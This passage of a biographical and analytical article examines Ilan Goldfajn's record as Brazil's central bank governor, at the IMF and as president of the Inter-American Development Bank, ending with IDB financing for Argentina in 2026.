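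Goldfajn argued that a sounder budget would let the bank reduce inflation with less harm to the economy, and in December 2016 Congress capped the growth of public spending. The cap may have reassured investors, but the bank was regaining their trust at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Conditions abroad also helped. In *Apontamentos do presidente do Banco Central, Ilan Goldfajn*, Goldfajn (2017) described the world economy that year as favourable to emerging countries, and to Brazil in particular. In the Leadership Matters interview, he said that part of his success was luck, because the shocks he met were manageable. He added that people judge central bankers by their results, regardless of how hard those results were to achieve.

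### Missing the target from below

Inflation was 2.95% in 2017, just below the 3% floor of the target band, and Goldfajn had to explain the miss in an open letter. It was the first time inflation had fallen below the band. Gulf Times' *Central bank chief must answer for slowing Brazil* compared the occasion to a victory lap, since inflation had been near or above the top of the band for seven years.

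The undershoot also suggests that rates had come down too slowly. In January 2017, after the first large cut, the Selic was still about eight percentage points above expected inflation. Lower rates could have supported an economy that forecasters expected to grow by only 0.5% that year.

Goldfajn attributed the miss to falling food prices. Grain production had risen by 27% to a record, and food prices fell further than in any year since the series began in 1989. Excluding food eaten at home, inflation would have been 4.54%, almost exactly the target. To offset cheap food, the bank would have had to push other prices up, then reverse course when food became more expensive again. He said the bank should ignore the direct effect of such shocks, whether they raised or lowered prices, and respond only if they spread to other prices. The bank had used similar reasoning for its adjusted target of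 2003, which allowed for a jump in regulated prices.

The bank also used its forecasting models to estimate how much each factor contributed to the 1.55-point miss. Supply shocks, mainly food, accounted for 1.30 points and the stronger real for 0.33. Higher commodity prices slightly offset these effects, while expectations and inflation carried over from 2016 made almost no difference.

Nobody had forecast such a fall in food prices, so the reply is convincing but incomplete. The reassuring figure of 4.54% includes regulated prices, which rose by 8%, while prices of industrial goods rose by only 1%. The method, detailed in Banco Central do Brasil's *Decomposição da inflação de 2017* (2018), also includes weak demand in "other factors" instead of measuring it separately. These factors lowered inflation by just 0.08 points overall, but a footnote in the letter splits the figure into −0.71 for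 market prices and +0.63 for regulated ones. Something besides the harvest and the currency was holding market prices down, and high interest rates in a weak economy are an obvious possible explanation.

It is less clear whether the bank should have known this at the time. In October 2016 its own inflation forecast for 2017 was still 4.9%, and faster rate cuts would have risked the trust it was trying to rebuild. By early 2017 its forecast had fallen below the target, which weakened the case for caution, and the bank began to cut faster.

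### Currency pressure and the truckers' strike

Copom cut the Selic twice more in early 2018, to 6.5%, and then stopped. Rising American interest rates were drawing money out of emerging economies, and Brazil had a presidential election in October. The dollar went from about R$3.30 at the start of the year to more than R$4.10 in September. In late May truckers blocked roads across the country for about ten days over the price of diesel, causing shortages of fuel and food. Prices rose 1.26% in June.

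This tested Goldfajn's claim that the bank treated all supply shocks alike. It had not cut rates faster when food was cheap, and it did not raise them now that food and fuel were scarce. The Selic stayed at 6.5% for the rest of his term, although, as Goldfajn noted, most central banks in emerging economies had to raise their rates that year. Inflation ended 2018 at 3.75%.

In 2002, when Goldfajn was a director, the bank had raised the Selic to 25% after the real fell. Brazil was much less exposed in 2018. Goldfajn put the current account deficit at 0.77% of national output, while foreign companies were investing 4.7%, so the country did not depend on lenders who might withdraw their money. Forecasters also expected inflation to stay close to the target. The bank had helped to bring those expectations down, but the deficit had begun to shrink before he arrived.

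*The Banker* named Goldfajn central banker of the year in 2017, and *Global Finance* named him best central banker in 2018.

### The BC+ agenda

The senators had also pressed Goldfajn about the price of credit. Bezerra Coelho told him that banks raised money at roughly the Selic rate and lent it at about 150% a year on personal loans and 400% on credit cards. Armando Monteiro added that four institutions supplied 76% of all credit. The gap between what a bank pays for money and what it charges borrowers is called the *spread*. Goldfajn said that lowering it permanently meant dealing with its causes, including taxes, weak collateral, uncertain regulation and subsidised loans that made other loans more expensive.

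He brought this work together in the BC+ agenda, which had four aims: cheaper credit, a more efficient financial system, more modern laws, and "financial citizenship", the bank's term for helping people use financial services well. By the end of his term, Goldfajn counted 68 measures, of which the bank had completed 41.

In 2018 the bank created two licences that let online lenders operate without a conventional bank behind them. A *direct credit company* lends its own money through an electronic platform, and a *peer-to-peer lending company* matches savers with borrowers. A government decree made it easier for foreigners to invest in these firms, and the bank simplified its rules for smaller institutions. It also signed an agreement with Cade, the competition authority, on how to divide their work. Goldfajn had declined to comment on that issue at the hearing.

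Another reform concerned loans at rates set by the state, which made up half of all credit in 2016. These loans barely responded to the Selic, and Goldfajn had agreed with Monteiro that too many of them weakened monetary policy. A 2017 law gave BNDES, the national development bank, a new lending rate closer to the market's. With less cheap public credit available, companies turned to investors, issuing R$151 billion of bonds in 2018, compared with R$80 billion in the twelve months to September 2017.

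Credit became cheaper. According to Goldfajn, the average spread on new loans fell from 33.7 percentage points in October 2016 to 23 in December 2018 for households, and from 12.4 in July 2016 to 8.2 for companies. The annual rate on unpaid credit card balances dropped from 475% to 285% after a new rule stopped banks from keeping customers in this type of debt for more than 30 days.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the reforms, because the Selic fell by 7.75 points over the same period and the recession ended. In his slides, the average interest rate on new loans was also higher in December 2018 (23.3%) than in December 2012 (20.6%), even though the Selic was by then lower than it had ever been before his term.

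The licences for new lenders are evidence against the charge that Goldfajn would favour the big banks. So is the fall in the two largest card-payment processors' market share, from 85.2% in 2015 to 73.6% in early 2018. However, most borrowers were still paying very high interest rates when he left.

### Pix

Pix lets people send money between accounts at different institutions within seconds, at any hour. Payment Expert's *How Brazil central bank built Pix* (2026) credits Goldfajn with proposing it. The bank's own history, Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2022), begins earlier, with a 2013 law that put the bank in charge of overseeing payment services. In 2014 the bank publicly called for cheap, real-time retail payments. It wanted private companies to build the system and held an international workshop in 2016 to encourage them, but they produced closed services, in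 which the payer and the recipient had to be customers of the same company.

In May 2018 the bank set up a working group, which more than 130 participants joined. Goldfajn's board approved the basic design on 20 December, and Banco Central do Brasil's *Comunicado Nº 32.927* (2018) announced it the next day. The central bank would write the rules and run the settlement platform, which would operate every hour of the year and settle each payment individually as the order arrived. Banks and payment companies could connect directly or through another participant.

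When Goldfajn left, the payment system was planned but not yet working. Under Campos Neto, the bank created a permanent forum in March 2019 to consult the industry on the rules. According to Central Banking's *Payments and market infrastructure development*, the bank began setting up the platform that year and launched Pix on 16 November 2020.

Pix became so popular that politicians argued over who deserved the credit. President Jair Bolsonaro used it in his 2022 re-election campaign, and Campos Neto, whom he had appointed, replied that it was an achievement of the central bank and that the working group had existed before his own arrival (Curto News' *Pix was not a project of the current management*). The academic paper *Open-access PIX* does not credit any one governor either. It attributes Pix to the bank's habit of guarding its own powers, ideas that central banks shared internationally,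 and large banks that did not stand to lose enough to block the project. For this last reason, Pix is also weak evidence of Goldfajn's independence from the large banks. His main contribution was deciding that the central bank would build and run the system, after years of waiting for private companies to do it.

### Autonomy and departure

Brazil's president could dismiss the governor at any time, and senators asked Goldfajn whether he wanted the bank to be independent. He preferred the term "autonomy", by which he meant freedom to pursue goals set by the government, because he defined an independent bank as one that chooses its own goals. He also favoured fixed terms for the governor and directors, but only once the country was ready. Senator Grazziotin objected that the plan would free the bank from the public and tie it to the financial markets.

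Temer's government had promised a constitutional amendment on the subject, but no law of any kind had passed when Goldfajn left office. Bloomberg's *Goldfajn sees new Brazil central bank chief sworn in by March* described this as the main failure of his term. After Bolsonaro won the October 2018 election, Goldfajn turned down an invitation to stay (Agência Brasil, 2018). Campos Neto, an executive at the bank Santander, took over on 28 February 2019.

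At the handover ceremony two weeks later, Goldfajn said that the bank already had autonomy in practice and now needed it in law. Máximo (2019), in *New Central Bank president advocates autonomy, low inflation*, reported that Campos Neto also called for formal autonomy in his first speech. Congress passed an autonomy law in February 2021. It gave the governor and directors fixed four-year terms and left the inflation target to the government, as Goldfajn had proposed in 2016.

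## Credit Suisse, the IMF and the Inter-American Development Bank, since 2019

Goldfajn returned to private banking in 2019 as chairman of Credit Suisse's advisory board in Brazil. News reports sometimes called him the bank's chairman in the country, but the Ministério da Economia's *Nota Pública* (2022), which summarizes his career, gives the narrower title. An advisory board offers managers opinions and contacts but does not run the business. He stayed for about two years, then left for Washington.

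### A year at the IMF

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, appointed Goldfajn head of the Western Hemisphere Department in September 2021, and he started on 3 January 2022. He had last worked at the Fund as a junior economist in the 1990s. The department's director supervises the staff who review the economies of the Americas and negotiate loans with the region's governments. The Fund's executive board decides whether to lend.

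Argentina was the biggest case. Its 2018 loan was the largest in the Fund's history, and the country could not repay it on schedule. In March 2022 the board approved a new programme of about $44 billion, most of which went towards repaying the old loan. Talks had begun well before Goldfajn arrived, so he joined for the last stage and the reviews that followed.

The IMF was also starting to lend for climate policy. According to Americas Quarterly's *New IDB President Ilan Goldfajn Will Face Serious Challenges*, Georgieva called him "instrumental" in developing such programmes for the region. A biography on the World Meteorological Organization's website credits him with overseeing the Fund's first Resilience and Sustainability Facility, which makes long-term loans to help countries prepare for shocks such as climate change. The facility serves countries worldwide, so the claim makes sense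 only for its first loans, to Costa Rica and Barbados.

By then inflation had returned across the region. In November 2022 Goldfajn told the newspaper Estadão that he expected high interest rates and a slowdown (interview republished by Mercado e Consumo). He said poverty had risen since the pandemic and that higher food and energy prices were making it worse. He wanted development banks to support cash transfers and food distribution in the meantime. Goldfajn had spent about ten months in his IMF post when he took leave to run for president of the IDB. Claudio Loser, who had once held the same post, thought Goldfajn's time there had been too short (Inter-American Dialogue's *What Should the New President of the IDB Prioritize?*).

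### The vacancy and the voting rules

The IDB's governors dismissed its president, Mauricio Claver-Carone, on 26 September 2022. An independent investigation had found evidence of an intimate relationship between him and a senior employee, whose salary he had raised by more than 45% in less than a year, according to Reuters' *Trump nominee Claver-Carone voted out at IDB, threatens legal action* (2022). The bank's 14 directors had unanimously recommended his removal. Claver-Carone denied any wrongdoing and partly blamed the Biden administration.

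Each of the bank's 48 member countries appoints a governor, usually its finance minister or central bank president. To win the presidency, a candidate needs a majority of the votes and the support of at least 15 of the 28 members in the Americas (IDB, 2022). Each country has votes in proportion to the capital it has subscribed.

The United States has about 30% of the votes, and Brazil and Argentina have 11.4% each. Together they hold nearly 53%, which satisfies the first condition, but they still need twelve more countries from the region to satisfy the second. The United States cannot choose a president alone, but it can block an election by not taking part, because the IDB's rules require the participation of governors with three quarters of the votes and the other members hold only about 70%.

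### Objections from Lula's advisers

Brazil formally announced Goldfajn's candidacy on 24 October (Central Banking, *Brazil formally nominates Goldfajn for IDB post*). The presidential runoff between Lula and Jair Bolsonaro, whose economy minister had chosen Goldfajn, was six days later.

Two of Lula's advisers had already objected to the nomination. Celso Amorim, a former foreign minister, wanted the bank to postpone its election until Brazil had a newly elected government. Guido Mantega, a former finance minister, also thought Goldfajn had the wrong background. A central banker "has a foot on the brake", he said, while a development banker has one on the accelerator. He preferred André Lara Resende, who had once run Brazil's development bank (The Business Standard's *Brazil IDB nomination meets resistance from Lula allies*).

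Lula won the runoff and authorised Mantega to write to the United States and the IDB's governors asking for a delay. Lula did this even though his vice-president-elect, Geraldo Alckmin, supported Goldfajn, according to *Analysis-Brazil's tussle over bank job hints at power of Lula's leftist aides* (Ayres and Viga Gaier, 2022). Congresso em Foco reported that Mantega claimed the nomination served Donald Trump's interests rather than Latin America's, though he did not question Goldfajn's competence. The charge was odd, because the governors had just dismissed Trump's own nominee and the Biden administration would soon back Goldfajn.

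The bank replied that its rules did not provide for a postponement. The US Treasury, which could have prevented a quorum, also wanted to keep the date. Mantega resigned from the transition team, and Amorim said that Lula had no view on Goldfajn. Arturo Porzecanski, an economist at American University, told Americas Quarterly that this neutrality was "crucial to the outcome".

Goldfajn played down the dispute. He compared himself to a player picked for the World Cup, with 99% of people accepting the choice and 1% wanting someone from their own club (MercoPress' *Goldfajn chosen new IDB boss* (2022)). Lula, the president-elect, had opposed the choice at least briefly, when he approved Mantega's letter. After the vote, Goldfajn predicted "harmony" with the new government and cited a message that Alckmin had posted in Lula's name.

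Another objection, raised by Ricardo Carneiro in the left-wing Brazilian magazine *Carta Capital*, was that it was uncomfortable for an IMF director to ask for votes from countries that dealt with his department. Goldfajn was on leave during the campaign and was not handling their loans, but a government that opposed him could not rule out his return to his old job.

### The vote

Five countries nominated candidates. The table combines the voting shares from the Ministerio de Hacienda de Chile's *Ministro de Hacienda valora elección de nuevo presidente del BID* (2022) with the results that people familiar with the vote gave to Bloomberg, whose report The Star published as *Americas bank picks top Brazilian as president* (2022).

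| Candidate | Nominated by | That country's share of votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilan Goldfajn | Brazil | 11.4% | 80% |
| Nicolás Eyzaguirre | Chile | 3.1% | 9.9% |
| Gerardo Esquivel | Mexico | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| Gerard Johnson | Trinidad and Tobago | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Cecilia Todesca | Argentina | 11.4% | Withdrew |

Argentina withdrew Todesca at the start of the meeting on 20 November and supported Goldfajn. An Argentine official told Bloomberg that in return the country would get several senior posts at the bank, including a vice-presidency. Almost no country other than Mexico voted for Esquivel. Goldfajn won, and Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, dismissed him as "more of the same" neoliberalism.

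Isabel Saint Malo, a former vice-president of Panama, called his 80% of the weighted vote a clear mandate. The count by country was much closer, with 17 of the 28 members in the Americas supporting him, two more than he needed. The United States, Brazil and Argentina accounted for about two thirds of his weighted vote. Peter Hakim of the Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington think tank, considered Goldfajn exceptionally well qualified but objected that the US share of the vote in practice let the United States decide who ran the bank.

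Saint Malo also noted that many people had wanted the bank to have its first female president. Todesca was the only woman among the five nominees. At the time, men held 21 of the bank's 27 managerial posts.

### More capital and a new way to use it

Goldfajn took office on 19 December 2022. Staff morale was low, but the bank and IDB Invest had arranged a record $23.4 billion of financing in 2021, up from $17.6 billion in 2019. The bank's leadership had approved a plan earlier in 2022 to reduce bureaucracy and attract more private money, and had asked for a proposal to increase the bank's capital. Some of the later reforms therefore began before he arrived.

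His own programme, IDBImpact+, combines a new strategy and 17 structural reforms with $3.5 billion of new capital for IDB Invest and $400 million for IDB Lab, according to the bank's biography of Goldfajn. Governments approved the money in March 2024. It went to these two affiliates rather than to the main bank, which lends to governments. In an interview for Americas Quarterly's *A Consensus-Seeker at the IDB*, Goldfajn said he started with the private sector because the member countries disagreed about a great deal but all accepted that private companies should drive growth.

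The new capital doubled what IDB Invest had. The affiliate also adopted a model called *originate-to-share*, in which it arranges a loan, keeps part of it and passes the rest on to other investors. Suppose it lends $100 million to a company building a solar plant. If it keeps the whole loan, the money is tied up until the company repays, perhaps fifteen years later. If it sells 60% to pension funds and insurers, it gets $60 million back and can lend that to another company. Selling 60% of the second loan brings back $36 million, and so on:

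100 + 60 + 36 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $250 million

By keeping 40% of each loan, IDB Invest could in theory support $250 million of loans with the original $100 million, but the total depends on whether investors want to buy the rest. Investors usually prefer reliable borrowers in stable countries, who need a development bank least. A bank that has to sell its loans may favor ones that sell easily, although keeping a share gives it a reason to check the borrowers carefully.

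### What the 75% measures

According to the Inter-American Development Bank's biography of Goldfajn, he expanded its financing by about 75% over three years, or roughly 20% a year on average. Financing grew by about 15% a year between 2019 and 2021. If these figures measure the same things, growth was already high and sped up under Goldfajn.

The increase also counters Mantega's worry that a central banker would restrain lending. But Goldfajn has argued against judging the bank by how much it lends. He told Americas Quarterly in 2024 that people treated the amount as a measure of how much good the IDB did, and that "this relation has completely broken". He wanted staff to explain what each programme was for, and named three tests: less poverty, progress on climate change, and higher productivity and growth.

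The 75% figure doesn't measure any of these. A loan can be large and achieve little, and it takes years to find out whether a road or a training scheme has raised incomes. The IDB's *President's Report 2025* (2025), subtitled "A Record Year of Increasing Scale and Impact", is Goldfajn's review of his own work, so evidence of impact from outside his office would count for more.

The 2024 profile was more critical of how he managed people. Some current and former employees, who were not named, complained that he was bringing private-sector values, and sometimes aggressiveness, to an institution that had to move methodically because it answered to many governments. Others in the region had long considered the bank insular and inefficient, so some friction was likely under any president who tried to change it. The profile did not establish how many staff shared the complaints.

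Goldfajn has also moved the bank further into public security. He said there was "huge demand" from governments for help against organised crime, and companies told him they could not invest where gangs were in control. The bank's regional programmes now include an Alliance for Security, Justice and Development, and he has written a post for its website, "Cracking Crime with AI".

### Venezuela, Peru and Argentina in 2026

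On 24 June 2026 the IDB accepted Venezuela's choice of a new governor and fully resumed relations with the country (EFE's *El BID anuncia el regreso de Venezuela tras nombramiento de nuevo representante* (2026)). The bank had stopped lending to Venezuela in May 2018, after the government defaulted. The appointment restores Venezuela's representation at the bank but does not clear its debt.

In late November the bank announced $10 billion of financing for Peru, over 50% more than the country had borrowed from it in the previous four years (Goicochea, 2026, *IDB unlocks $10 bln in financing for Peru*).

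Goldfajn then flew to Buenos Aires, where he met President Javier Milei and his economy minister, Luis Caputo, on 1 December. Press reports of the visit mention both $6 billion and $18 billion for Argentina. El Litoral's *El Gobierno acordó con el BID un programa de financiamiento* (2026) explains that the $6 billion is for 2027 alone and the $18 billion covers 2025 to 2027. The bank's announcements for each year also add up to about $18 billion.

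| Year | Amount | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $5 billion | Operations the bank approved |
| 2026 | $7.2 billion or more | Announced package, including a $550 million guarantee |
| 2027 | $6 billion | $4 billion for national and provincial governments, and a $2 billion target for IDB Invest |

In April 2025 the bank planned $10 billion for the three years, and the programme has since grown by 80%. Much of it is still only planned, and according to iProUP's *El Gobierno y el BID acuerdan un financiamiento de u$s6.000 millones* (2026), the announcement for 2027 listed no individual loans, conditions or payment dates.

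The money matters to Milei because private investors have been reluctant to lend. Argentina had recently suspended sales of a dollar bond maturing in 2029 because the interest rates buyers wanted were too high, according to M24Digital's *Milei consiguió un nuevo respaldo financiero del Banco Interamericano de Desarrollo* (2026). Goldfajn said that the IDB was there so that Argentines would borrow less. He argued, reasonably, that the bank's support lowers the cost of credit, but $4 billion in new public loans will reduce Argentina's debt only if the government uses them in place of more expensive borrowing. He also said that the bank's support did not follow the electoral calendar, but Argentina will elect a president in 2027, and the promised money will help the incumbent even if the bank does not intend it to.

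Goldfajn praised Milei's budget cuts and asked for patience with inflation. He recalled bringing it down from 11% to 3% in Brazil, where falling food prices had helped, and said that starting from 30% would take longer. He would not give a date, saying "The last mile costs quite a lot" (M24Digital's *El presidente del BID advirtió que la estabilidad no alcanza para crecer* (2026)).

He also warned that stability was "a very important condition for development" but not a "sufficient" one (Martinez, 2026, *El titular del BID pidió "paciencia" con la inflación*). Argentina now had to turn stability into investment and jobs. He saw the best prospects for foreign capital in minerals, energy and food, and his itinerary included a lithium project in Salta that IDB Invest is financing. But mines take years to produce results, so he wanted quicker help for housing, employment and small businesses,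 which provide about 70% of Argentine jobs. He mentioned a $900 million programme to train young people.

This goes further than his argument to Brazilian senators in 2016 that low inflation does not hurt growth. A country can have low inflation and still grow slowly, as Brazil did after he brought inflation down.

Goldfajn's five-year term ends in December 2027. Lula won re-election in October 2026 with 51.8% of the vote (Ogier, 2026, *Brazil selloff looms as Lula wins fourth term*), so the government that tried to delay Goldfajn's election will decide whom Brazil nominates next.
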